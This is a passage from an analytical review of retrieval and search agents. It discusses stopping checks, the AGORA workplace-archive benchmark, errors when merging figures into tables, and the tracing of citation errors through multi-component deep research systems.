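| FLARE | −76%, −0.1 | −79%, −6.3 | −72%, −3.2 |
| Approximation of DRAGIN | −43%, +0.1 | −50%, −0.4 | −38%, −0.1 |

FLARE and DRAGIN are confidence rules that trigger a search when the model has low confidence in the words it is generating. The whole-evidence check instead prompted the agent's underlying model to judge whether the evidence was sufficient. On HotpotQA, this check stopped 43 per cent of runs, often too early, and scored 1.9 points lower than HALT on word overlap with the reference answers.

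With generated claims, HALT saved a modest number of searches and lost almost no accuracy. Roh and Han conclude that it was the only distinct method to save searches and also pass their test for ruling out an accuracy drop of 2 points or more. But the DRAGIN approximation saved far more searches with about the same accuracy, and may well be just as good. It failed the test because its results were less certain, and the interval for its change in accuracy on HotpotQA ran from −3.3 to +2.4 points.

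Accuracy was also low throughout, at 30.6 per cent on HotpotQA and 8.3 per cent on MuSiQue without any stopping rule. This left little room for stopping early to reduce it.

The check was more useful for an agent that stopped too soon. A 7-billion-parameter agent nearly always stopped on its own, but on 51 per cent of HotpotQA questions at least one claim was still unmatched. Making it continue on those questions until every claim matched or the budget ran out raised its accuracy on them from 16.2 to 32.3 per cent. Using the full budget on all of them gave 31.1 per cent, so most of the gain came from searching longer. The check helped by picking out the questions that needed a longer search. Over all HotpotQA questions, accuracy rose by 7.1 points with generated claims.

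HALT doesn't save tokens, because the checking model reads more text than the agent avoids. But on HotpotQA it cut the average time per question from 47.4 seconds to 40.6 with generated claims and 30.9 with annotated ones.

The check also rarely stopped a search when the agent searched all of Wikipedia. Even with annotated claims, every link had a match on only 6.4 per cent of HotpotQA questions, compared with 67.6 per cent in the small collections. The agent's accuracy on that 6.4 per cent was 39.1 per cent, against 10.9 per cent overall. The agent was therefore more likely to be right when a question passed the check, but too few questions passed to save much searching.

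### When the checker is wrong

Google's sufficient-context agent also looks for missing parts, but it writes its list during the search. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a doctor who asks about a patient's medication, diet and allergic reactions. The first search finds the medication and the diet. The agent compares the snippets and a draft answer with the question, notes that allergies are missing, and suggests searching for "rashes" or "adverse events".

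Rashtchian and Juan's system answered 90.1 per cent of 824 multi-hop questions correctly while choosing among four document collections. They compare the complete system with standard RAG, but it also plans searches and rewrites queries, so the result doesn't show how much the checker contributes.

The doctor names all three topics, so the checker can tell when one is missing. The question about ACL's requirements doesn't name them, so a checker could approve an answer that omits the page limit. HALT could make the same mistake if its list of claims left out the limit.

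Roh and Han tested an extreme case of a wrong list by giving HALT the claims from a different question. The check should almost never have passed, but it did on 3.4 per cent of 2WikiMultihopQA questions and 19.6 per cent of HotpotQA questions. Ordinary bad lists were safer, because when none of the generated claims named a relevant page, HALT never stopped the search and the only harm was extra searching.

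A checker can also keep an agent searching when further searching won't help. *Harness-Search* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses an auditor that tries to write an answer from the evidence the agent has kept. If the auditor finds a gap, the agent must change direction and continue. On BrowseComp-Plus, the full system kept 57.8 per cent of the relevant documents, and removing the auditor lowered this by 5.7 points.

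But most rejections didn't lead to new evidence. In 1,667 cases, the auditor rejected a proposal to stop while documents that directly supported the answer were still missing. The agent later found at least one of them in 347 of those cases, about a fifth. In another 1,277 cases, the agent had already retrieved all the supporting documents when the auditor rejected its proposal. Some of those rejections may still have been justified, because the auditor has access only to what the agent has kept, and the agent may have discarded something important. In that case, the agent needed to go back through its earlier results instead of searching in a new direction.

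Mistakenly rejecting the evidence leads to more searches, but mistakenly approving it ends the run. A second role that reviews the evidence may not prevent mistaken approvals if it misses the same problems as the first. In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues used the same model for the agent, the auditor and the evidence manager. Using a stronger model for the auditor and evidence manager raised the share of relevant documents kept to 66.6 per cent, but this result doesn't show how much of the gain came from better auditing and how much from better record-keeping.

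The checker also needs an option for evidence that doesn't exist. If the patient had no allergic reaction, there may be no mention of one in the records, and the agent could search for rashes until its budget ran out. *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (Dong, Lin and Ding, 2026) describes a system that can decline to answer if important gaps remain after the last round and new searches are returning mostly irrelevant material. In the doctor's case, the agent could usefully give the medication and diet, report that it found no record of an allergic reaction, and list the files it searched.

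## Skipped files and exhausted budgets: the AGORA workplace archives

HALT's small test collections held a few paragraphs per question, so an agent could have read everything. *AGORA* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on eight collections of workplace documents, with 9,664 files and 372 million tokens in total. Even the smallest has 22 million tokens, far more than a model can take in at once, so the agent has to choose which files to open and can easily leave out one that it needs.

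The collections cover agriculture, architecture, business, education, finance, health, law and technology. Each is a single folder of text files containing real reports, yearbooks and tables, some not in English. For each of the 362 questions, the agent gets one collection and a command line, which it can use to list files, search for strings with grep and run short programs. It has no semantic search or internet access. Every answer is a single number in a set format, so a program can grade it without an LLM judge.

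The harness allows one hour and 200 turns per question, where a turn is one command and its result. An agent that runs out of time, turns or context (the amount of text its model can take in) before answering gets no mark.

### Writing questions that are hard to search for

An agent built on OpenAI's Codex wrote the questions. It started from passages full of numbers and tables, used semantic search to find related facts in other files, and wrote a question that needed several of them. It then checked the question for shortcuts. If words in the question led to the evidence within one or two searches, or named something the solver was supposed to work out, the agent replaced those words with descriptions.

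Guo and colleagues then dropped every question that DeepSeek-V4-Pro could answer from memory. They gave the rest to GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and dropped those that all three solved. Codex checked the reasoning behind the remaining questions, and people did a final review.

The rewriting made some questions very artificial. One business question requires the agent to compare growth rates in telecoms and then divide the difference by the number of top-level requirements in a security standard for card payments. Finding several files and reconciling their figures is ordinary office work, but with questions like this one, AGORA's scores are a poor guide to how often an agent would fail at it.

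### One question from search to answer

The answer to one health question is the annual rate of change in admissions to substance use treatment for one group of patients. The question describes the group without naming it, so the solver has to identify it from a section on planned medication for opioid treatment in an older national report. The clues fit patients admitted for heroin use.

An agent could list the files, search for "admissions", and open the older report to identify the group. It then needs counts from four files: the older report, which covers several years, two documents describing the data for single years, and a later report. From these it takes the largest count and the most recent one. If they are *n* years apart, the annual rate of change is

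*r* = (latest count / largest count)^(1/*n*) − 1

Guo and colleagues give the answer as −17.051 per cent. The counts below are invented, but they lead to the same answer.

| File | Year | Admissions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Older national report | 1 to 5 | rising from 300,000 to 380,000 |
| First single-year document | 6 | 400,000 |
| Second single-year document | 7 | 370,000 |
| Later report | 9 | 228,293 |

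The largest count is 400,000, three years before the latest, so *r* = (228,293 / 400,000)^(1/3) − 1 = −17.051 per cent.

If the agent skips the first single-year document, the largest count it finds is 380,000, in year 5, and its answer is −12.0 per cent. Skipping the later report gives −7.5 per cent. Skipping the second single-year document doesn't change the answer, because that document's count is neither the largest nor the latest, so an agent can miss this required file and still get full marks.

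### The scores

The table gives accuracy in per cent, overall and in three of the eight domains.

| | All questions | Business | Finance | Law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 59.4 | 72.0 | 41.0 | 51.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.7 | 38.0 | 53.8 | 62.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 50.0 | 38.0 | 56.4 | 51.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.9 | 42.0 | 46.2 | 51.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.1 | 34.0 | 38.5 | 31.4 |
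| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 11.3 | 12.0 | 2.6 | 17.1 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 6.4 | 2.0 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |

The questions are hard but answerable. In a sample of 40, people answered 33 correctly and Gemini-3.1-Pro answered 24. Annotators then reworked all 40 and confirmed the reference answers.

The last filter probably helped Gemini. Every question it removed was one that GPT-5.5 and both DeepSeek models had solved, so each removal took a correct answer from those three models, but took one from Gemini only if Gemini could have solved it too. Guo and colleagues acknowledge a possible slight bias against the three screening models. Gemini leads GPT-5.5 by 215 to 198 on the questions that remain. If the filter removed 100 questions and Gemini could have solved 80 of them, GPT-5.5 would lead instead on the unfiltered set of 462, with 298 right (64.5 per cent) to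 Gemini's 295 (63.9 per cent).

The ranking also changes between domains. Gemini comes first in five of the eight domains but fourth in finance, and business is its best domain but GPT-5.5's worst. Guo and colleagues conclude that difficulty depends largely on the combination of model and domain, but the harness seems to matter at least as much. When they reran 104 of the questions in OpenHands, a harness with more features, GPT-5.5's score rose from 54.8 to 68.3 per cent. In business it went from 5 correct answers out of 13 to 10, so its weakness there may have had little to do with business documents. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's score fell in OpenHands, from 11.5 to 2.9 per cent.

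### Five kinds of failure

Guo and colleagues labelled every wrong run and grouped the labels into five categories. The right-hand column shows what each category could look like in the health question.

| Label | What the agent did | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incomplete inspection | Skipped a required document | Never opens the first single-year document |
| Evidence misidentification | Inspected the right files but took the wrong value | Takes the number of patients on one day instead of admissions |
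| Resource exhaustion | Ran out of context, turns, time or computing resources | Prints whole reports until its context is full |
| Unfollowed instructions | Ignored a stated requirement | Gives the total fall instead of the annual rate |
| Hallucination | Made up an answer or forgot earlier findings | Invents a count for a missing year |

If an agent found only one of the two Minnesota permit reports, AGORA would classify the error as a skipped document, whereas MADQA would classify it as a comprehension failure.

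The main failures for nearly all the models were incomplete inspection, misidentified evidence and unfollowed instructions. Hallucination affected less than 12 per cent of questions for each of the five strongest models and about 40 per cent for the small ones. Resource exhaustion varied most across models, affecting 69.6 per cent of questions for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite but no more than 1.1 per cent for either DeepSeek-V4 model. It was the most common failure for GPT-5.5, at 24.6 per cent of questions.

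These percentages are of all 362 questions. GPT-5.5's 24.6 per cent is 89 questions, more than half of its 164 wrong answers.

Some of the labels deserve more trust than others. Guo and colleagues don't report who or what assigned them, or whether a second labeller would have agreed. The eight models produced 1,916 wrong answers, so a language model may well have assigned many of the labels. Resource exhaustion is the safest label, because the harness log records when a run hit a limit. The log also records which files an agent searched, but a labeller still has to decide which ones it needed, and another file may contain the same figure. Wrong values and ignored instructions are even harder to tell apart, because an agent that uses the number of patients on one day instead of the number of admissions has arguably made both errors.

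### Running out and answering wrongly

GPT-5.5's exhausted runs and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's wrong answers count the same in AGORA, but they would affect an office differently. If all 89 exhausted runs ended without an answer, GPT-5.5 submitted 273 answers and got 198 of them right, or 73 per cent. DeepSeek almost never ran out of budget, so it submitted an answer to nearly every question and got about 46 per cent right. An office worker using GPT-5.5 would often get no answer and know that the run had failed, while one using DeepSeek would get a wrong answer more than half the time, with no warning.

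The remedies also differ. A larger budget can't do much for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which stops well within the present one. It might help GPT-5.5, depending on which limit the runs hit. The one-hour limit is a plausible cause, because all the models ran at their highest reasoning setting, which makes each turn slower. If the context filled up instead, more time wouldn't help, and the agent would need to print less text per command or keep shorter notes.

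### Whether longer work helps

Among runs that ended in an answer, the correct ones mostly took a low to moderate number of turns, and the longest were mostly wrong. Guo and colleagues infer that an agent that fails to solve a question early rarely recovers by searching longer. As with DeepRead and MADQA, the pattern could also arise because harder questions take more turns and are more often answered wrongly. The turn counts also leave out runs that ended without an answer, which could be a quarter of GPT-5.5's runs.

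Web-search agents can keep working long after the error that causes them to fail. In the 1,243 failed runs that Liang and colleagues collected, the agents made an average of 16.7 more tool calls and generated 47 per cent of their tokens after that error. Because the collection contains only failures, it can't show how often an agent makes a serious mistake and then fixes it.

In the paper's comparison of eight agents, those that searched least never found the decisive evidence in 29 to 33 per cent of their failures, against 16 to 19 per cent for those that searched most. So searching longer seems to reduce missed evidence. But more than half of the heavy searchers' failures came from mishandling candidate answers or neglecting a condition in the question. These errors make up a larger share of their failures partly because missed evidence is rarer.

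*Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) varied the turn budget for search agents trained by four methods. Allowing more turns in testing than in training never raised accuracy by more than 0.3 points. But these agents averaged only four to eight search turns even with a limit of 32, so most of them had no use for the extra turns. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* reports that a cap of 20 searches preserves 86 to 92 per cent of accuracy, so the later searches helped, but much less than the first 20.

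It would be useful to rerun GPT-5.5 with a higher limit on the 89 AGORA questions where it exhausted its budget. If it solved 18 of them, its score would pass Gemini's.

### What one missing file costs

Suppose a question needs five files, and the agent has a 90 per cent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance that it finds all five is

0.9⁵ = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

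So an agent that finds each required file 90 per cent of the time will find all five for only 59 per cent of such questions. To find all five 90 per cent of the time, it would need to find each file about 98 per cent of the time. A final check that recovered half of the missed files would raise the chance of finding each file from 90 to 95 per cent, and the chance of finding all five from 59 to 77 per cent. This is one reason to require an agent to check every part of a question before it stops searching.

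Real searches aren't independent. The two single-year documents in the health question probably have similar names, so an agent that finds one is likely to find the other. If the agent always finds all five files or none, the chance of a complete set is 90 per cent. If it never misses more than one file per question, the chance is only 50 per cent, because the five 10 per cent risks of missing a file never overlap and so add up. The agent finds 90 per cent of the files on average in both cases, so that average can't show how often it has everything it needs.

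The more documents a question requires, the less likely an agent is to find them all. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026) uses an artificial company archive of about 500,000 documents, and some of its questions require every document in a group of four to ten. If an agent had a 90 per cent chance of finding each document, again assuming independence, it would find all four 66 per cent of the time and all ten 35 per cent of the time.

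Ninety per cent is also too high for some kinds of search. *PatentAgentBench* (2026) tested agents on finding earlier documents that could invalidate a patent. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model than GPT-5.5, found 31.8 per cent of the documents that annotators had listed. Unlisted documents might sometimes have worked too, so this figure may understate how useful its results were.

The way an archive is organised affects these chances. Guo and colleagues asked the same 104 questions but gave the agents all eight collections at once. GPT-5.5 answered 59 correctly when each collection had its own labelled folder, about the same as the 57 it got before, but only 40 when every file was in one folder. The questions and the evidence were the same, so the extra errors must come mainly from the search.

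### Command-line search and semantic search

AGORA's agents could search only by exact words, and the questions had been rewritten to remove the words that led to the evidence. Semantic search might have helped the agents match a description such as "planned medication support" to the wording in a report. But it might have helped less than expected, because the agent that wrote the questions had semantic search and may have rewritten those that were too easy to answer with it. No model had semantic search in the evaluation, so the scores don't show how much it would have helped.

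*Is Grep All You Need?* compared grep and semantic search directly on a different kind of text, using 116 questions about past conversations. When results went straight into the model's context, grep beat semantic search in every pairing of harness and model, by 1.7 to 23.3 percentage points. When results went into a file that the agent had to open, semantic search did better in five of the ten pairings. This change alone reduced GPT-5.4's accuracy with grep from 93.1 to 55.2 per cent. The "grep only" label is slightly misleading for one harness, which began every run by showing the agent 15 results from a semantic search.

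Command-line search can also work on much larger collections. In *GrepSeek*, Salemi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to search 21 million Wikipedia passages with shell commands. Across eight question sets, it did 5.7 per cent better in relative terms than the best competing system, and it came first on five. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) reports that command-line agents beat strong lexical and semantic search systems on several standard retrieval tests.

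So the lack of semantic search doesn't by itself explain AGORA's low scores. But grep can search for a person or place named in a question, and AGORA's questions mostly hide the names. A fairer test would give the same model grep, semantic search, or both, on questions with and without names. Sun and colleagues' question set would suit this test because 125 of its 500 questions are designed to share few words with the document that answers them.

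## Figures put under the wrong company, year or unit: tables built from many documents

Each AGORA question has a single number as its answer, but an analyst comparing five companies over four years needs a whole table. An agent can read every figure correctly and still put some in the wrong cells. These errors are hard to spot because every number in the table appears in the documents.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe such errors in finance tasks in *AlphaEval*, a benchmark of 94 tasks from seven companies. They tested 14 combinations of agent product and model, including Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.2. In their example, an agent correctly reads revenue of $50 million for one company and $30 million for another, then swaps the two in its table. They put the rate of these mapping errors at about 5 per cent for tasks with fewer than 20 data points and about 25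 per cent for tasks with more than 100.

### How firm are the AlphaEval figures?

Those percentages are weak evidence because Lu and colleagues give no counts and don't say whether the rate is the share of values in the wrong cell or the share of tables with at least one such error. If it is the share of values, a table with 100 figures would have about 25 in the wrong place. Agents also get much worse as tables grow.

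If it is the share of tables, agents may not get worse at all. Suppose each value has a 0.3 per cent chance of ending up in the wrong cell, independently of the others. The chance that a table of *n* values contains at least one mapping error is

1 − 0.997ⁿ

which is 5 per cent for 18 values and 26 per cent for 100. The same small error rate per value would therefore reproduce both of the published figures.

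Also, only 3 of the 22 finance tasks ask for figures from annual reports, while 14 ask for market research reports and 5 for critiques of startup pitches. Lu and colleagues report near-perfect scores for Codex on the data extraction tasks, which is hard to reconcile with a quarter of the values being in the wrong place. Larger tables plausibly contain more mapping errors, but the rates are too uncertain to use for planning.

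Lu and colleagues describe two further problems. When a press release and a regulatory filing give different figures, agents don't consistently prefer the filing, as a financial analyst would. Agents also read documents in the order they receive them and give more weight to later ones, so an important figure in an early document can be missing from the final output even though the log records that the agent opened it. Lu and colleagues don't report how often either problem occurs. Running the same task with the documents in a different order would be an easy way to measure the effect of order.

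### Six kinds of error and how to catch them

Suppose an agent has to compare Halden with two other invented toolmakers, Ostrow and Lindell. The correct table looks like this, with revenue in millions of dollars:

| | Revenue 2022 | Revenue 2023 | Employees 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halden | 480 | 552 | 2,400 |
| Ostrow | 300 | 330 | 1,500 |
| Lindell | 90 | 99 | 450 |

Revenue for 2023 adds up to 981. The next table shows six ways to go wrong using figures that are all genuine.

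| Error | What the agent does | Result | Check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong company | Swaps the 2023 revenues of Halden and Ostrow | Halden shrinks by 31% and Ostrow grows by 84% | Compare growth with the rates in the companies' reports (15% and 10%) |
| Wrong year | Enters Ostrow's 2022 revenue under 2023 | Ostrow has 300 in both years | Look for identical figures in different years |
| Wrong unit | Copies 99,000 from Lindell's report, which is in thousands | Lindell earns $220 million per employee | Compare revenue per employee across companies (normally $220,000 to $230,000) |
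| Wrong definition | Takes Ostrow's gross sales of 352, before returns and discounts | Ostrow grows by 17% instead of 10% | Copy the row label along with each figure and compare the labels |
| Overlapping parts | Adds all three companies, although Ostrow owns Lindell and already includes its revenue | Total of 981 instead of 882 | Look up subsidiaries before adding |
| Missing part | Leaves Ostrow out of the total, with no overlap between the companies | Total of 651 instead of 981 | Count the figures against the list of companies |

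Each check misses some errors. Checking the total wouldn't reveal that Halden and Ostrow had been swapped, because the total would still be 981. A check for implausible growth alone would also miss the swap if it affected both years, because 10 and 15 per cent are both ordinary growth rates. Using the wrong definition is the hardest error to catch by arithmetic, because gross sales of 352 are plausible for a company of Ostrow's size.

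AlphaEval reports a similar problem with definitions. Startup pitches often give separate counts of registered, monthly active and core users, and agents cite a user count without naming the category or cite the wrong one. In one task, a healthcare platform reached 20,000 users but had only 70 core users, so an agent that confused the two would badly misjudge demand.

### Filling a table section by section

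*Beyond Isolated Dots* (Zhong, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents fill tables better when they choose which sections to read. The study first appeared in July 2025, but the scores here come from a later version that tested models from 2026. The study has 447 tasks based on research papers, Chinese companies' annual reports, court documents and medical case reports. The prompt names the columns, and the model must work out the rows and fill in the cells.

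The agent has two tools. One returns a document's table of contents with the length of each section, and the other returns up to 8,000 characters of a chosen section. It must produce the table after at most ten iterations. Zhong and colleagues compared this agent with three alternatives: putting the full documents into the prompt, giving the model the 50 best-matching chunks from a semantic search, and giving an agent only the document names and a web search tool.

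They scored the tables by Cell F1, which is like MADQA's page F1 but counts table cells instead of pages. An LLM judge, GPT-4o, gives each cell between 0 and 1 point for agreement with the reference table, and a correct number in the wrong row gets 0. An agent that fills in 20 cells of a 30-cell table and gets 15 of them right has a precision of 75 per cent and a recall of 50 per cent, so its Cell F1 is 60 per cent.

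Section reading helped most with annual reports, as these Cell F1 scores in per cent show:

| | Full documents | Retrieved chunks | Section reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46.7 | 45.0 | 60.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39.9 | 34.2 | 62.0 |

But the first column's name, "full documents", is misleading, because the harness cut off any text beyond the model's input limit, which was 131,000 tokens for DeepSeek and 200,000 for Claude. Of the financial values, 19 per cent first appear after 128,000 tokens. Some of the gain from section reading must therefore come from reaching text that was cut from the "full documents".

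Results for Gemini 3 Flash support this explanation. It had a limit of a million tokens and scored 55.1 per cent on the longest financial tasks with the documents in its prompt. The other eleven models, all with much lower limits, scored between 22.7 and 40.7 per cent. A fairer test would compare section reading with the results of a model that can take in all the reports at once.

On research papers and court documents, the section-reading agent often did worse than a model with the documents in its prompt. The limit of ten iterations may be one reason. The legal tasks average about eight documents each, so if every iteration allows one tool call, an agent that opens every table of contents has only two calls left for reading. These documents are also short enough to fit into the prompt, so the agent gains little by reading selectively.

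The web search agent did worst in most combinations of model and subject. It had to find the right documents online before extracting anything, so its low scores reflect both failed searches and errors in building the table.

Many of the lost points came from empty cells. When models worked from the supplied documents, they recovered 80 to 90 per cent of the rows but filled in only 45 to 56 per cent of the required cells. In the cells they did fill, they were much better at copying numbers than at calculating them. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 86.2 per cent on copied numbers and 45.7 per cent on financial calculations.

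Other values were clearly in the wrong row. In a table of tumour patients, Claude Opus 4.6 recovered every row and column but scored only 61 per cent on the cells. It filled two rows with the details of the same 34-year-old man, although the patients in those rows were 41 and 25. Some cells in the first row still counted as correct, because the man who belonged there had had the same operation. The two rows were identical in all six fields that Zhong and colleagues print, so a simple search for duplicate rows would have caught the mistake.

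A careful person can do much better on the financial tasks. A graduate annotator with search tools scored 92.9 per cent on financial tables and 85.8 per cent on legal ones, but 42.4 per cent on research papers and 34.0 per cent on medical reports. The sample was only 16 tasks across the four subjects. The annotator may have scored low on research papers and medical reports for lack of expertise, as Zhong and colleagues suggest, or because the reference tables summarise the sources in ways another reader wouldn't.

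### Lists with something missing

In Zhong and colleagues' main test, the model is told which documents to use, but an agent must often also work out what belongs in the table. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 200 tasks on the open web. One task, whose answer has 533 rows, is to list every concert Taylor Swift gave on tour between January 2010 and May 2025, with the date, name, country, city and venue.

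An agent that finds 520 of the 533 concerts could get every detail right and still give the wrong answer to "How many concerts were there?" Nothing in the rows shows that 13 are missing. Counting rows helps only if the agent can get the expected number from another source, such as the published total for each tour.

WideSearch counts a task as a success only if the whole table is correct, with no missing or extra entries. In 2025, the best average success rate was 5.1 per cent, from a system in which one OpenAI o3 agent divided the work among several others. The best average F1 on individual cells was 62.2 per cent, from a similar system using Claude Sonnet 4. These results are from models released by mid-2025 and don't show how well current agents would do.

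As with AGORA's required files, small risks of error add up when everything has to be right. The English tasks average 939 values each. An agent that got each value right 99.9 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would produce a perfect table of that size only 39 per cent of the time. People working alone, with any tools and no time limit, produced perfect tables for 20 per cent of a sample of 20 tasks.

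The agents' recall was well below their precision, so they left out more than they got wrong. Wong and colleagues found that agents often failed to split a question into all its parts, or gave up after an unsuccessful search. They may also have read too little. Agents working alone opened an average of one to six pages per task, whereas human annotators consulted 44. The annotators used some of those pages to double-check facts, so agents didn't need to open as many, but a gap this large makes omissions likely.

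Repeated attempts helped with individual facts more than with complete tables. Wong and colleagues ran Kimi K2 up to 128 times on each task and kept its best result. Cell F1 rose to nearly 80 per cent, but the share of tasks with at least one perfect table stayed below 20 per cent. Picking the best of 128 tables requires the answer key, which a real user doesn't have.

### Values mixed up between filings

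Agents can lose or mix up figures even when they don't have to search for documents. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), Shaik, Gomes and colleagues at Microsoft gave three commercial chat systems the files along with each question. The harder part of the benchmark has 120 questions that professionals might ask about Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Three LLM judges check each answer against a list of about 45 claims. GPT-5.5 Thinking got 59.3 per cent of the claims right, Claude Opus 4.7 got 56.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 45.7.

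Some of the errors came from dropping figures or mixing them up between filings. One question asked what percentage of a company's shares was held by the shareholders it had contacted before and after its annual meeting, in two consecutive years. A model entered "N/A" for the earlier year, although that year's filing clearly gives the figures. A check for empty cells would have flagged the error, and the model could then have gone back to the filing.

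Another question required a company's operating cash flow per dollar of deferred preneed revenue ("preneed" means funeral and cemetery arrangements bought in advance). The model instead used preneed revenue, which is defined differently, and divided $945 million by $16 billion to get about 0.06. Dividing by deferred preneed revenue, which was $1.76 billion, gives the correct answer of about 0.54.

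A mistake like this can make several claims wrong, because later parts of an answer often build on earlier ones. A system that scored 59.3 per cent therefore did not necessarily make a separate mistake on each claim it got wrong.

More reasoning barely improved the same model's score. GPT-5.5 scored between 59.1 and 59.8 per cent at four reasoning levels, although the highest used about twice as much computing power as the lowest. This may be because extra reasoning helps little once a model has chosen the wrong figure, but the overall scores aren't enough to rule out other explanations.

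### Why a calculator can't repair a wrong input

A well-known remedy for arithmetic errors is to have the model write a short program and then run it. Shu, Liu and Xie (2026), in *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering*, used this method in a system for company reports. Arithmetic mistakes made up 38.8 per cent of the errors in their basic system, and they report that running code removed 88.0 per cent of those mistakes.

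That is a large improvement, but even perfect arithmetic would have left the other 61.2 per cent of the errors. In the full system, data extraction was the largest remaining category, with 29.6 per cent of errors. Extraction's share can rise even if extraction gets no worse. If a system makes 100 errors, 20 of them in extraction, and better arithmetic removes 34 of the others, the same 20 extraction errors become about 30 per cent of the total.

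A program runs without an error message whether it divides 945 by 16,000 or by 1,760. It contains only the numbers, so it can't detect that one of them has the wrong definition. Halden's false growth rate of 0.4 per cent also came from correctly dividing two revenue figures, only one of which included rentals.

To prevent such errors, the system has to retrieve the right figure before it starts calculating. Shu and colleagues trained their search model on passages that are easy to confuse: the same measure for another year or company, a related measure such as cost of revenue instead of revenue, and a figure for one division instead of the whole company. The model's recall in the top five results was 9.71 percentage points higher than that of a general semantic search. They also stored each table row with its column headings, so that a number wouldn't lose its year when the system split the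 document into passages.

Code can help catch input errors too if each figure is labelled with its company, period, unit, definition and source. A program could then reject a sum that mixes dollars with thousands of dollars, or a comparison between Halden's revenue including rentals and its revenue excluding them. But the model usually has to supply those labels. If it copies the $16 billion and labels it "deferred preneed revenue", the program will accept the figure, and only a comparison with the original filing will reveal the mistake.

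## Merging sources that disagree: errors inside three deep research systems

A deep research system searches the web and writes a long report with citations. The model that writes the report often can't check a figure against the original filing, because it works from other models' notes and may never see the filing.

These systems divide the work among several components. A searcher fetches web pages and shortens them by extracting snippets or writing a summary. A researcher combines this material into notes with citations. An orchestrator assigns research tasks and assembles the notes into the final report.

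Each component shortens what it receives, and a source, a date or a qualification is easy to cut. One sentence about Halden, the invented toolmaker, could change like this:

| Written by | Text | Lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halden | Excluding rentals, revenue rose 15 per cent in 2023. | |
| Searcher | Halden's revenue rose 15 per cent in 2023 [annual report]. | The exclusion of rentals |
| Researcher | Halden's revenue is growing by 15 per cent [annual report]. | The year |
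| Orchestrator | Halden is growing by 15 per cent a year. | The source |

The last sentence is false, because revenue grew by only 10 per cent in 2022. If another note gives the 10 per cent figure, also without a year, the orchestrator has two growth rates that seem to conflict and no way to tell that they are for different years.

### Tracing a sentence back to its origin

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through the three open-source systems that ranked highest among open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench in May 2026: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. The benchmark's questions call for long reports. The study used 20 of the English questions and the logs of what each component received and wrote.

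The basic test compares one sentence with the inputs of the component that wrote it. GPT-5 mini, the judge, looks for supporting passages in those inputs and then checks the citations. A sentence that needs a citation can fail in four ways, shown here with examples from AI-Q's reports:

| Label | Rule | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucination | The inputs don't fully support the sentence | A sentence about Japanese food buyers includes two points that are in none of the notes |
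| Uncited input reliance | The sentence depends on a passage that has no citation | The report repeats an uncited remark about how trading models can show which data they used |
| Uncited output | Cited passages support the sentence, but it has no citation | The report drops a note's citation of Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter |
| Insufficient citations | The sentence's citations leave out a source it needs | The report gives average durations for central bank reserves, but not the document that the note cited for them |

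A "hallucination" here is a sentence that the inputs don't support, though it may still be true. The article cited for the Japanese example discusses some of the extra points, so they may have come from the model's training data.

Under the last rule, a sentence fails if a note cites two sources for a claim and the report keeps only one, even when that source is enough to support the claim.

The judge applies a simpler test to snippets, checking whether the full page supports them. A snippet can fail if it leaves out necessary context.

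To trace an error, Hirsch and colleagues start with a sentence in the final report whose citations don't support it. If the orchestrator's inputs don't support the sentence either, they attribute the error to the orchestrator. Otherwise they move to the component that wrote the supporting passage and check that passage against the component's own inputs. They repeat this until they find a mistake or reach a web page.

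In one case, the search summary stated that a new US Space Force office would share its tracking data with civilian users, but none of the retrieved pages mentioned this. The researcher repeated the claim and cited those pages, and the orchestrator put it in the report, where readers would see real articles listed as its sources. The researcher and the orchestrator had both reproduced their inputs faithfully, so the error was traced to the summary.

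The tracing stops at the first mistake it finds, so it can miss mistakes made earlier. If a researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the tracing attributes the error only to the orchestrator.

Hirsch and colleagues also had two people label each of 50 sentences from AI-Q, and a third settled disagreements. The method's labels matched the human labels for 76 per cent of the sentences (a Cohen's κ of 0.62, against 0.71 between the first two people), and its supporting passages matched for 75 per cent. The annotators' instructions describe only the inputs that AI-Q's orchestrator receives, so this check probably didn't cover the search summaries or the researcher's notes.

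### Where the mistakes were

The table gives the share of sampled sentences (or snippets) with a mistake, and the share of errors in the final reports that began with each component.

| Component | Model | Mistakes | Share of final errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **AI-Q** | | | |
| Snippets from one page | Tavily search service | 3.8% | 0% |
| Summaries of several pages | Tavily search service | 62.0% | 0.4% |
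| Researcher | Nemotron Nano 30B | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| Planner (writes the outline) | GPT-5.2 | 22.0% | 0% |
| Orchestrator | GPT-5.2 | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| **MS-Agent** | | | |
| Snippets from one page | GPT-5 nano | 6.4% | 0% |
| Summaries of one page | GPT-5 nano | 0.9% | 0% |
| Researcher | GPT-5 mini | 46.6% | 0% |
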